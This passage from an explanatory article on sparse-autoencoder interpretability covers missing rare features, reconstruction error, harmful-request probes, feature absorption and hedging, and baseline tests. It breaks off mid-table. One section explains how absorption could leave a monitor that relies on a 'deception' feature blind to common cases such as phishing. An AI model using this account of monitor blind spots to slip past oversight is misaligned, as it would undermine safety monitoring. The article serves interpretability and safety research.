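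The 60% figure is only a rough measure of the gap. The SAE covers a single layer, and the model may represent some boroughs more clearly at another. The test can also miss features that exist, because the automatic descriptions it relies on are sometimes wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature in another model that picked out Italian concepts almost perfectly, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone following the three steps would have recorded Italy as missing.

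A concept can also lack a feature of its own and still be represented by a combination of features in the list. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City. Similarly, a borough might be the only place that activates a particular set of features for London, rivers and football clubs. Someone searching the list for the borough's name would find nothing, even though the SAE had preserved the information.

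### The frequency rule

Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues measured this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with single-word names that have few other meanings, and counted each name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The counts are imperfect because they can include other uses of a name, such as "lead" as a verb. Common chemical elements almost always had a feature and rare ones did not, and the pattern was similar in the other three categories.

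A concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features. The table shows this calculation for the three SAEs.

| SAE width | Dead features | Live features | One over live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 970 per billion tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 per billion tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 85 per billion tokens |

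Suppose a small town's name appears 200 times per billion tokens, or once in 5 million. An SAE would need roughly 5 million live features to have an even chance of including one for the town. The 4-million SAE, with 2.7 million live features, probably lacks one, and the 34-million SAE probably has one. For a village mentioned 20 times per billion tokens, an SAE would need about 50 million live features to have the same chance. If 65% of its features were dead, as in the largest SAE, its width would have to be about 143 million. The share of dead features rose with width, so the required width could be larger.

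Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rule is related to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE with N live features covers the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency proportional to 1/N.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why an SAE would cover the most common concepts first. Suppose that concept i appears in a share p_i of inputs and is always either fully present or absent. If the SAE has no feature for it, the loss is 1 whenever the concept appears. If it has one, the loss is only the sparsity penalty, λ. Adding the feature therefore lowers the average loss by

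p_i(1 − λ),

which is largest for the most frequent concepts, however little they matter to the model's behaviour.

This derivation does not hold for concepts that vary continuously. The time of year, for example, might correspond to a position on a circle in activation space. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they added features, up to several dozen, with each feature covering a shorter arc. A wide SAE might therefore use its extra features to divide a common concept more finely and leave out rarer concepts.

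How bad this gets depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the ith most common concept fall as i^−(1+α), and let the loss on a concept that has n features fall as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that an SAE of width N covers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an SAE ten times wider would cover only about six times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single very common continuous concept took up so many features that an SAE with 100 million of them covered only 3 million concepts. Nobody knows α and β for real language models, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. Reassuringly, when the toy data also varied in strength, as real concepts may, the SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra features.

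Some of the extra features in Claude 3 Sonnet's larger SAEs drew finer distinctions. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger SAEs also had features for new concepts, including a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

The frequency rule implies that a concept common enough to have a feature in the smallest SAE should usually have one in the largest too. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes from 2024, checked this for safety-related features. Of the 22 published for the 1-million SAE, only 7 had a counterpart among those published for the 34-million SAE. The missing ones included features for phishing, betrayal and secretly spying on people. But as a commenter pointed out, Anthropic had published only a selection, so many of the other 15 may exist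 in the larger SAE. The notes make a more lasting point by separating two questions: whether a concept is present when its feature fires, and whether an important concept has a feature at all. Most of the evidence for the published features concerned the first.

Wider SAEs alone are unlikely to close the gap. Templeton and colleagues thought they had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet has. They expected that finding them all, at every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model had. Training the SAE on text that contains the concepts of interest more often would take less, but it isn't clear how much this would help. The SAEs' training text was very similar to the model's, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two frequencies.

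### What the reconstruction leaves out

Counting missing concepts requires a list of concepts to look for, but reconstruction error measures how much an SAE misses without one. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so their features left up to 35% unexplained.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigated what this error contains, using SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its main test was whether a linear function of the activation could predict the error. In the toy example from the first section, if the activation is 3d₁ + d₂ and the SAE has a feature only for d₁ (French), the error is d₂, the question direction. A linear function that keeps the d₂ part of any activation and discards the rest predicts this error exactly. Error made up of missing features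 should therefore be largely predictable by a linear function.

Depending on the SAE, a linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the SAE's error, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's size from token to token. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so the errors seem to depend more on the text than on chance differences between training runs.

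The predictable part of the error shrank as the SAEs got wider, as expected if wider SAEs pick up missing features. The remainder, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed about constant in the middle layers when L0 was held fixed. They suspect that it consists mostly of something other than features the SAE hasn't yet learned. To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automatic test. These differences are small. The stronger evidence is that nonlinear error barely changed across SAEs of very different widths. If that pattern continues, some error will remain however wide the SAE is.

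Replacing the encoder didn't help much either. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions and used a search procedure to find better feature strengths for each activation. This reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

Some of what the SAE leaves out also affects the model's predictions. When researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Engels and colleagues added back either the linear or the nonlinear error and found that each restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to its size. Researchers normally leave the reconstruction error in place when they ablate features, so if part of a concept is in the error, the model can still use that part after they have removed every feature with the concept's label.

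### Harmful requests in unfamiliar data

The lack of borough features is harmless, but people do want to detect when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on this concept because they wanted a task that mattered outside interpretability research and on which they could compare SAEs directly with a simpler method.

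The simpler method was a linear probe trained on layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The alternative was a probe that could use only a few SAE features. The researchers expected the ordinary probe to do well on data like its training data but to be at a disadvantage on other data, because with thousands of inputs it could fit accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to the few most relevant SAE features should be less prone to this if SAE features correspond to the model's own concepts.

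The training data combined harmful requests from the public dataset HarmBench with harmless ones from another, Alpaca. The researchers added jailbreaks, text intended to trick a chatbot into complying, to some harmful requests. They made others harmless but kept the alarming words, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The unfamiliar test data came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making requests harmless, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 test examples of the same kind and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

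Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training data and similar data, and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar data.

SAE features did worse. No single feature could separate even the training examples properly. A probe with around 20 features could, and it did nearly perfectly on similar data, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data, where the researchers had expected it to win. The SAEs had originally learned from general text, and training them further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

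It is less clear why the features fell short. Smith and colleagues offer four explanations and suspect a mixture of them:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in the model's own terms.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE's features for the relevant concepts are unclean.
- Some of the necessary concepts may be missing from the feature list.
- The SAE may represent accidental differences in the data just as well as it represents harmful intent, so limiting the number of features doesn't steer the probe towards the right ones.

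Only the third is about completeness. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test provides little evidence about completeness. Marks thought that an SAE might not yield better probes than the ordinary method even if it broke activations into understandable features with nothing missing. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse performance than the ordinary method would have been acceptable, but that a wide gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

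Marks's objection is convincing for the probes with few features, but it mostly doesn't apply to another comparison by Smith and colleagues. They trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features. If the SAE had no reconstruction error, this probe would score the same as one trained on the raw activations. Using the original SAE lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018 on similar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, from about 0.999 to about 0.951. At the lower score, the probe would misrank about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. With the SAEs retrained on chat, the drop was still 0.039.

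This is the study's best evidence that the SAE discards something relevant to harmful intent, and the loss hardly showed on familiar data. It doesn't quite prove that the information is gone, because both probes were trained on familiar examples, and the one trained on reconstructions may have learned a worse direction when a better one was available. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar data would help distinguish these possibilities.

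All of these tests use people's labels for harmful intent, which might not match any concept the model has. In the discussion where Marks objected, another reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would come closer to testing for concepts the model uses, since its refusals don't depend on a dataset's definition of harm.

Smith's team reduced its work on SAEs after this study, citing other disappointing results as well. It kept SAEs as one tool among several.

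### Probing across 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 tasks, so their results don't depend on a single task that could be a bad fit for SAEs. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players' names to telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a probe on them.

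They then asked what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes. Without them, the practitioner had five kinds of classifier to choose from, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For every task, the practitioner chose whichever did best on validation data, and the researchers recorded how it did on separate test data. They repeated this with SAE probes among the options. Choosing on validation data avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

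With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't help on average when there were few training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. They also didn't help when some labels were wrong. In that test, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because wrong labels would have misled the practitioner's choice. On eight datasets where the test data differed in kind from the training data, logistic regression generally did better, as in the DeepMind study.

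One of those eight tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. By contrast, Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active one on average when Claude 3 Sonnet read the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. The "living room" description suggests a wider concept than the feature covers, so a person reading the list would think it was more complete than it is.

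Stronger baselines also weakened a result that had favoured SAEs. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activity anywhere in a text instead of its activity on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested their version of this method, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When the competing probes also used the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

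The results are stronger evidence about the usefulness of SAEs than about their completeness. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features might improve probes only slightly. But the comparisons do show that a linear probe can often detect a concept more reliably than any small group of features can. A researcher who suspects that a model represents a concept should therefore train a probe for it before concluding from the feature list that the model doesn't.

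### Discovering concepts nobody has specified

In all these comparisons, researchers chose the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this explains the poor results. When the concept is known, a researcher can collect examples of it and train a probe on the raw activations, which contain more information than the SAE's reconstruction. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher is trying to discover the concept.

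One of their examples is a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. They treated each description as a hypothesis about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from methods such as topic modelling or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. Another study used the same approach on the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots, and found that the people giving them often preferred toxic responses.

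Peng, Movva and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that headlines about protests get more clicks, the researcher can label which headlines are about protests and test the claim without the SAE. The test still works if the feature missed half of the protest headlines, but a detector that relied on the feature would miss them.

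The negative studies partly support this argument. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless examples responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions. They removed this clue and others like it before the main comparison. This probably helped the linear probe on unfamiliar data, so the published gap may understate what SAEs contributed. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found a feature for ungrammatical text that seemed to conflict with the labels in the grammar dataset CoLA. When three language models voted on 1,000 of its sentences, the results differed from about 25% of the labels.

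But simpler methods could make some of the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that ordinary logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences in CoLA. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an SAE feature for punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe also pointed to punctuation when they ran it over a large body of other text and looked at where it responded most strongly. SAEs can still separate clues that a single probe would blend into one direction, and they are convenient because many already have searchable descriptions. Their weakness at detection is better established than the size of their advantage over other methods at discovery.

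Peng, Movva and colleagues propose using an SAE to find a concept and then a probe to detect it. This is sensible for most research, but it gives less help to someone who needs a complete list of concepts. Testing a concept after finding it weeds out false discoveries, but it can't reveal the concepts the SAE missed, which by the frequency rule are disproportionately rare ones. Marks observes that many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. An auditor who finds no feature for sabotaging code, for example, could train the SAE further on text about sabotage or train a probe on examples of it. Either would be a better test than searching the existing list, but the auditor would need to have thought of sabotage already.

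## First letters of words: a feature that fails to fire where it should

A sparse autoencoder can have a feature for a concept but still miss some instances of it, because the feature can fail to fire on cases its label covers. In feature absorption, a more specific feature fires on those cases and supplies the general concept's direction itself. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found and named this effect in *A is for Absorption*, using the task of identifying a word's first letter, which has exact answers.

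Gemma 2 2B, the main model studied, takes whole tokens as input rather than letters, so it has to learn spelling from its training text. It names first letters reliably even for long tokens, although its full spelling gets worse as tokens get longer. So when a first-letter feature fails to fire on a word, the model probably still knows the word's first letter.

### Looking for a feature for each letter

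Each prompt contained a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. The researchers recorded the residual stream on the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing. They then took SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. For each letter, they chose the feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one or two features were clearly more similar than the rest.

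They scored each feature as a classifier by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the words it fires on that start with the letter, and recall is the share of words starting with the letter that it fires on. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Features varied widely, but no SAE's features matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have precise features that missed many words, while those with a high L0 tended to have features that caught most words but also fired on words starting with other letters.

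One of the better features was number 6510 in a 16,000-feature SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59. It looks like a feature for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Feature 1085 fires on "short" instead, and otherwise only on variants of the word, such as "SHORT". Anyone labelling it from its examples would therefore call it "short" and not think of spelling.

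### Which feature carries the S in "short"

To find out which features the model's answer depended on, Chanin and colleagues ablated them one at a time on the token "short", leaving the reconstruction error in place. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by well under 0.5. A drop of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter about 400-fold.

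Feature 1085 might have mattered for some reason unrelated to the S direction, for instance because the model needs to know which word it is spelling. To test this, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature's decoder direction. If p is the probe direction, scaled to length one, and d is the decoder direction, the remainder is

d′ = d − (d · p)p.

Ablating only this remainder no longer had a significant effect. The cosine similarity between d and p is 0.12, so the removed part makes up about 1.4% of d's squared length, yet it accounts for nearly all of the feature's effect on the first letter.

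A feature with a small component along the probe direction can still have a large effect if it fires strongly. Its contribution along that direction is its activation strength multiplied by its cosine similarity with the probe. Feature 1085 has about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity but fires about five times as strongly, so they contribute about the same amount. Since feature 6510 does not fire on "short", the comparison presumably uses its strength on other S words.

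The model may treat "short" like any other S word, since the S direction is in the activation either way. The SAE just divides the activation among its features differently for "short". The ablation result is good evidence that the model uses this direction, but it doesn't show that the model has a unit combining "short" with "starts with S".

The researchers also tried to change the model's answer by editing the first-letter features. For each word, they set the feature for its true first letter to zero and set the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its average strength on words starting with that letter. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often shifted the prediction substantially, but the effect varied widely between words, from a complete change to none. Absorption would produce this pattern, although the researchers didn't check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed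 ones.

### Why training favours absorption

The word "short" starts with S, as do many other words. When a specific concept implies a more general one like this, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by absorbing the general concept into the feature for the specific one.

Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". Suppose they are perpendicular unit vectors and always appear at strength 1. The activation is then s for other S words and s + w for "short". The SAE has one feature for each concept, and δ is the amount of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

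| Feature | Encoder reads | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | s − δw | s |
| "Short" | w | w + δs |

On "short", the S feature fires at (s − δw) · (s + w) = 1 − δ, and the "short" feature fires at 1. Together they add

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w,

so the reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is. The sum of feature strengths, however, is 2 − δ. On other S words, only the S feature fires, at 1. If "short" makes up a share q of all inputs and other S words a share r, the average penalty is λ times

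q(2 − δ) + r.

This falls steadily as δ rises, so the SAE does best at δ = 1, where the S feature is completely silent on "short".

The proof by Chanin and colleagues lets the second decoder direction grow longer than one, which most SAEs don't allow. Scaling it back to length one makes the "short" feature fire more strongly, at √(1 + δ²). The total on "short" becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. But the argument compares only SAEs of the form in the table, so it doesn't show what training would produce.

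To see what an SAE learns in training, the researchers built a toy model with four concepts, each with its own perpendicular direction in a 50-dimensional space. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. Then the researchers let the second concept appear only when the first did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE still learned the correct decoder direction for the first concept, but its encoder switched that feature off whenever the second concept was present. The second concept's decoder direction became a mixture of both concepts' directions. The features for the other two concepts were unaffected.

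In this toy model, the second concept is present in a fifth of the cases where the first is present, so the first feature has a recall of 80%. Its precision is perfect, so a researcher who looked only at examples where it fires would find nothing wrong with it.

Absorption can also be partial. In further runs, the researchers varied the general concept's strength slightly, or let the specific concept occasionally appear alone. The table shows how strongly the SAE's two features fired in these runs.

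| Toy version | General concept | Specific concept | General feature | Specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concept varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| General concept varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| General concept varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Specific concept sometimes alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |

The specific feature adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't match inputs where the ratio differs. The general feature fires weakly to make up the difference, and doesn't fire at all when the general concept is weak enough.

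An SAE can learn absorption without a penalty on feature strengths. A batch top-k SAE, which instead limits the average number of active features, also showed absorption on a toy model with 12 concepts. Representing two concepts with one active feature lets such an SAE activate another feature for something else.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a measurement, which they repeated for each letter:

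1. Find the main features for the letter. There may be more than one, because of splitting. In one SAE, for example, separate features covered capital "L" and lowercase "l". They counted an extra feature if adding it to a small probe raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active feature on those words, using gradients.
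4. Count a word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. The capital and lowercase "L" features don't raise the rate, because together they cover the letter and their labels are accurate.

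The rate probably understates the problem. It leaves out partial absorption and words where several features share the S direction. It also covers Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers only up to layer 17, because from about layer 18 the model has already copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will answer. After that, ablating features on the word has little effect, even if the SAE still absorbs concepts there.

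Even so, absorption turned up in every SAE the researchers tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied a lot between letters but had no clear pattern across layers. It was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0.

A benchmark has since confirmed both trends. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000. For six of the designs, absorption got worse as width increased, and for the seventh it barely changed. A higher L0 reduced it. Their version of the measurement replaces ablation with the share of the activation's component along the probe direction that each feature supplies:

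(f_i d_i · p) / (x · p).

This works at every layer and can detect partial absorption, but it no longer tests whether the model uses what the feature supplies.

Papers also don't always use "absorption" in the same sense. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use it for cases where one shared direction, such as one for fruit, replaces separate features for apples and pears.

### Why width and L0 don't solve it

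Width and L0 both affect absorption. Raising L0 weakens the pressure to activate fewer features, but it also makes first-letter features fire on more words that start with other letters. The best L0 also varies by letter. In the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues examined, features for many letters had their best F1 scores at an L0 of around 30 to 50, while those for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

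A narrower SAE has fewer specific features to absorb general ones, but it has a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that when an SAE has room for only one of two related concepts, it mixes some of the other into that feature. Suppose there is a feature for "starts with S" but none for "short", and its direction is s + εw. If the feature fires at 1, the squared error is ε² on other S words and (1 − ε)² on "short". If "short" makes up a share c of S words, the average error on S words is

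(1 − c)ε² + c(1 − ε)²,

which is smallest at ε = c. Mixing in a little of "short" therefore reduces the error. In a toy version with c = 0.2, the trained feature's similarity to the specific concept was about a quarter of its similarity to the general one. The calculation gives a fifth, but the trained feature could also fire more strongly when both concepts were present, which makes it worthwhile to mix in slightly more.

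To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 features to an existing SAE and continued training. If the old features had been standing in for the missing ones, they should lose some of the new features' directions. They lost much more than would be expected for random directions, especially in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, and hedging was still detectable in SAEs with 65,536. In one case, an old feature for "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link to CSS style sheets, lost some of the direction of a new feature for those style sheets.

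A narrow SAE therefore replaces a feature that misses cases with one whose direction is mixed with those of other features. Very wide SAEs also show some hedging, since they too lack features for many concepts.

### Nested SAEs and other remedies

The most successful remedy so far changes the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged an SAE's features in nested groups, like Russian dolls. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it, and the training loss adds up the errors of all the groups:

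Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. The smallest group has to describe everything with few features, so it tends to learn general concepts.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the S feature is in the smallest group and the "short" feature is outside it. If the S feature fires on "short", the small group reconstructs s but not w, so its squared error is 1. If the S feature doesn't fire, the group reconstructs neither, and the error is 2. Absorption reduces the sparsity penalty, but this outweighs the extra error only if the penalty is very heavy.

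Bussmann and colleagues first saw the difference in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had features of their own. A nested SAE with 25,000 features also had a feature for each name, but its general feature for female words still fired on both.

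On Gemma 2 2B, they compared nested and ordinary batch top-k SAEs with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, using SAEBench's tests.

| Measure | Batch top-k SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main features per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

That is a large reduction in absorption for a small loss in reconstruction, though training took about 50% longer. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs, the design whose absorption barely grew with width, had the least absorption of the seven designs.

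But the smallest groups are effectively narrow SAEs, so hedging affects them more. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two faults. Absorption subtracts some of the specific concept from the general feature's encoder and hedging adds some, so in the right proportions the two could cancel out. In a toy model with one general and three specific concepts, giving the small group's error a weight of 0.25 produced nearly perfect features. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs and kept absorption low. Such weighting is unlikely to remove both faults completely, since different pairs of concepts can need different weights.

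Another proposal is to tie the weights, so that each feature's encoder and decoder use the same direction. Absorption requires the two directions to differ, because the S feature reads s − δw but adds s. With tied weights, it would also add s − δw on words such as "sun", where there is no w to subtract, and the reconstruction would suffer. In toy models, tying removed absorption, even with ten concepts in nine dimensions, though the reconstruction was no longer perfect. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the removal of absorption as an advantage of tying. The toy results don't show how much tying would reduce accuracy on a language model, and tying doesn't protect against hedging, which affects both encoder and decoder.

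A more direct approach is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assigned specific features to general ones and let a specific feature fire only when its general one did. On GPT-2 Small, both this design and Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than ordinary top-k SAEs. SAEs using matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over, did worse than the ordinary ones, although they too are meant to learn hierarchies. The tree design has many dead features, and features that fire together don't always form a sensible hierarchy. In one such SAE, a feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" did.

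Lower absorption doesn't necessarily mean better features overall. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five SAE designs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known concepts, 10,880 of them in hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the concepts best, though imperfectly, despite poor reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports nearly the reverse on the same benchmark. With 100 active features, its Matryoshka SAE had an average similarity of 0.375 to the true directions, the lowest of four designs, while an ordinary top-k SAE reached 0.825. Differences in training settings might explain the conflict. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption on first letters is therefore stronger than the evidence that they find the right features in general.

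### Monitoring or ablating the wrong feature

A monitor that relies on feature 6510 to detect words starting with S will miss "short", even though the S direction is present and the model uses it. The same could happen with a feature labelled "deception". If phishing emails are common enough in the SAE's training text to have their own feature, that feature might absorb the deception direction, and the "deception" feature would not fire on phishing. The saving from absorption in the derivation above is proportional to q, the frequency of the specific case, so the gaps may well fall on common kinds of deception as well as obscure ones. Applying this to deception is an extrapolation, since the main measurements concern first letters.

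Absorption also produces false negatives in causal tests. Feature 6510 doesn't fire on "short", so ablating it there has no effect. A researcher who tried only that feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use first-letter information on this word. Choosing test words on which 6510 fires would avoid the null result, but the researcher would then miss the words on which it fails to fire.

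A better test removes the direction p instead of the named feature, by replacing x with x − (x · p)p. This removes the S component whether it comes from a feature or from the reconstruction error. If the model's answer changes, the researcher can measure how much each active feature contributes along p. On "short", this would lead to feature 1085.

Both steps need a probe, which requires correctly labelled examples. These are easy to get for spelling but much harder for deception. Chanin and colleagues suggest a possible clue that needs no labels. In their toy models, absorption left a characteristic mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder directions. Such mismatches can have other causes, so they could only indicate which features to check.

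## Random baselines and supervised ceilings: what good scores show

Researchers usually judge an SAE by scores such as how accurately it reconstructs activations or how well a language model can label its features. To interpret a score, they need to compare it with a random baseline, which is what an SAE would get without learning anything about the model, and with the score of a nearly ideal feature list, built by hand for a well-understood task.

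### Recovering known features

The most direct test uses artificial activations, because researchers then know the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, matching the data exactly, which isn't possible with a real model. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with any SAE feature was above 0.8.

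When all the directions were equally common, two SAE designs each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared up to about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Three of the four designs then explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well even when most of its features are wrong, although ordinary top-k SAEs did much better.

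This artificial setting is probably more crowded than a language model. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical similarity of 0.1, so 20 features active at strength 1 produce a false reading of about 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 along the direction of an absent feature. With 3,180 absent features, about 40 would have false readings above 1 by chance. For 160 active features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives a false reading of about 0.26, with only about 5 of 73,728 features above 1. This comparison is rough because real features don't point in random directions.

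Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their synthetic benchmark as a lower-bound test, because a design that fails when activations really are sums of directions is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence about how a design will perform on a language model. The advantage of top-k SAEs on the synthetic data did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where partly random versions scored about as well as trained ones.

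A feature can also have the right direction and never fire on the concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 concepts well in eight dimensions. All 22 had a close match among the features of a well-trained SAE, but two of the matching features never fired when their concept was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the matching features never did. One cause is that the network can store two concepts in opposite directions, d and −d. A similarity score that ignores the sign matches one SAE feature to both concepts, although the feature fires on only one. Ablating the feature doesn't affect the other concept, but steering along the same direction can.

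### Partly random SAEs on a real model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only when it fires.
- **Frozen encoder:** each feature responds to a random direction, and training adjusts only its threshold and what it adds.
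- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each feature's decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

In the study's main result, these baselines score close to trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The table gives fuller results for batch top-k SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

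| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
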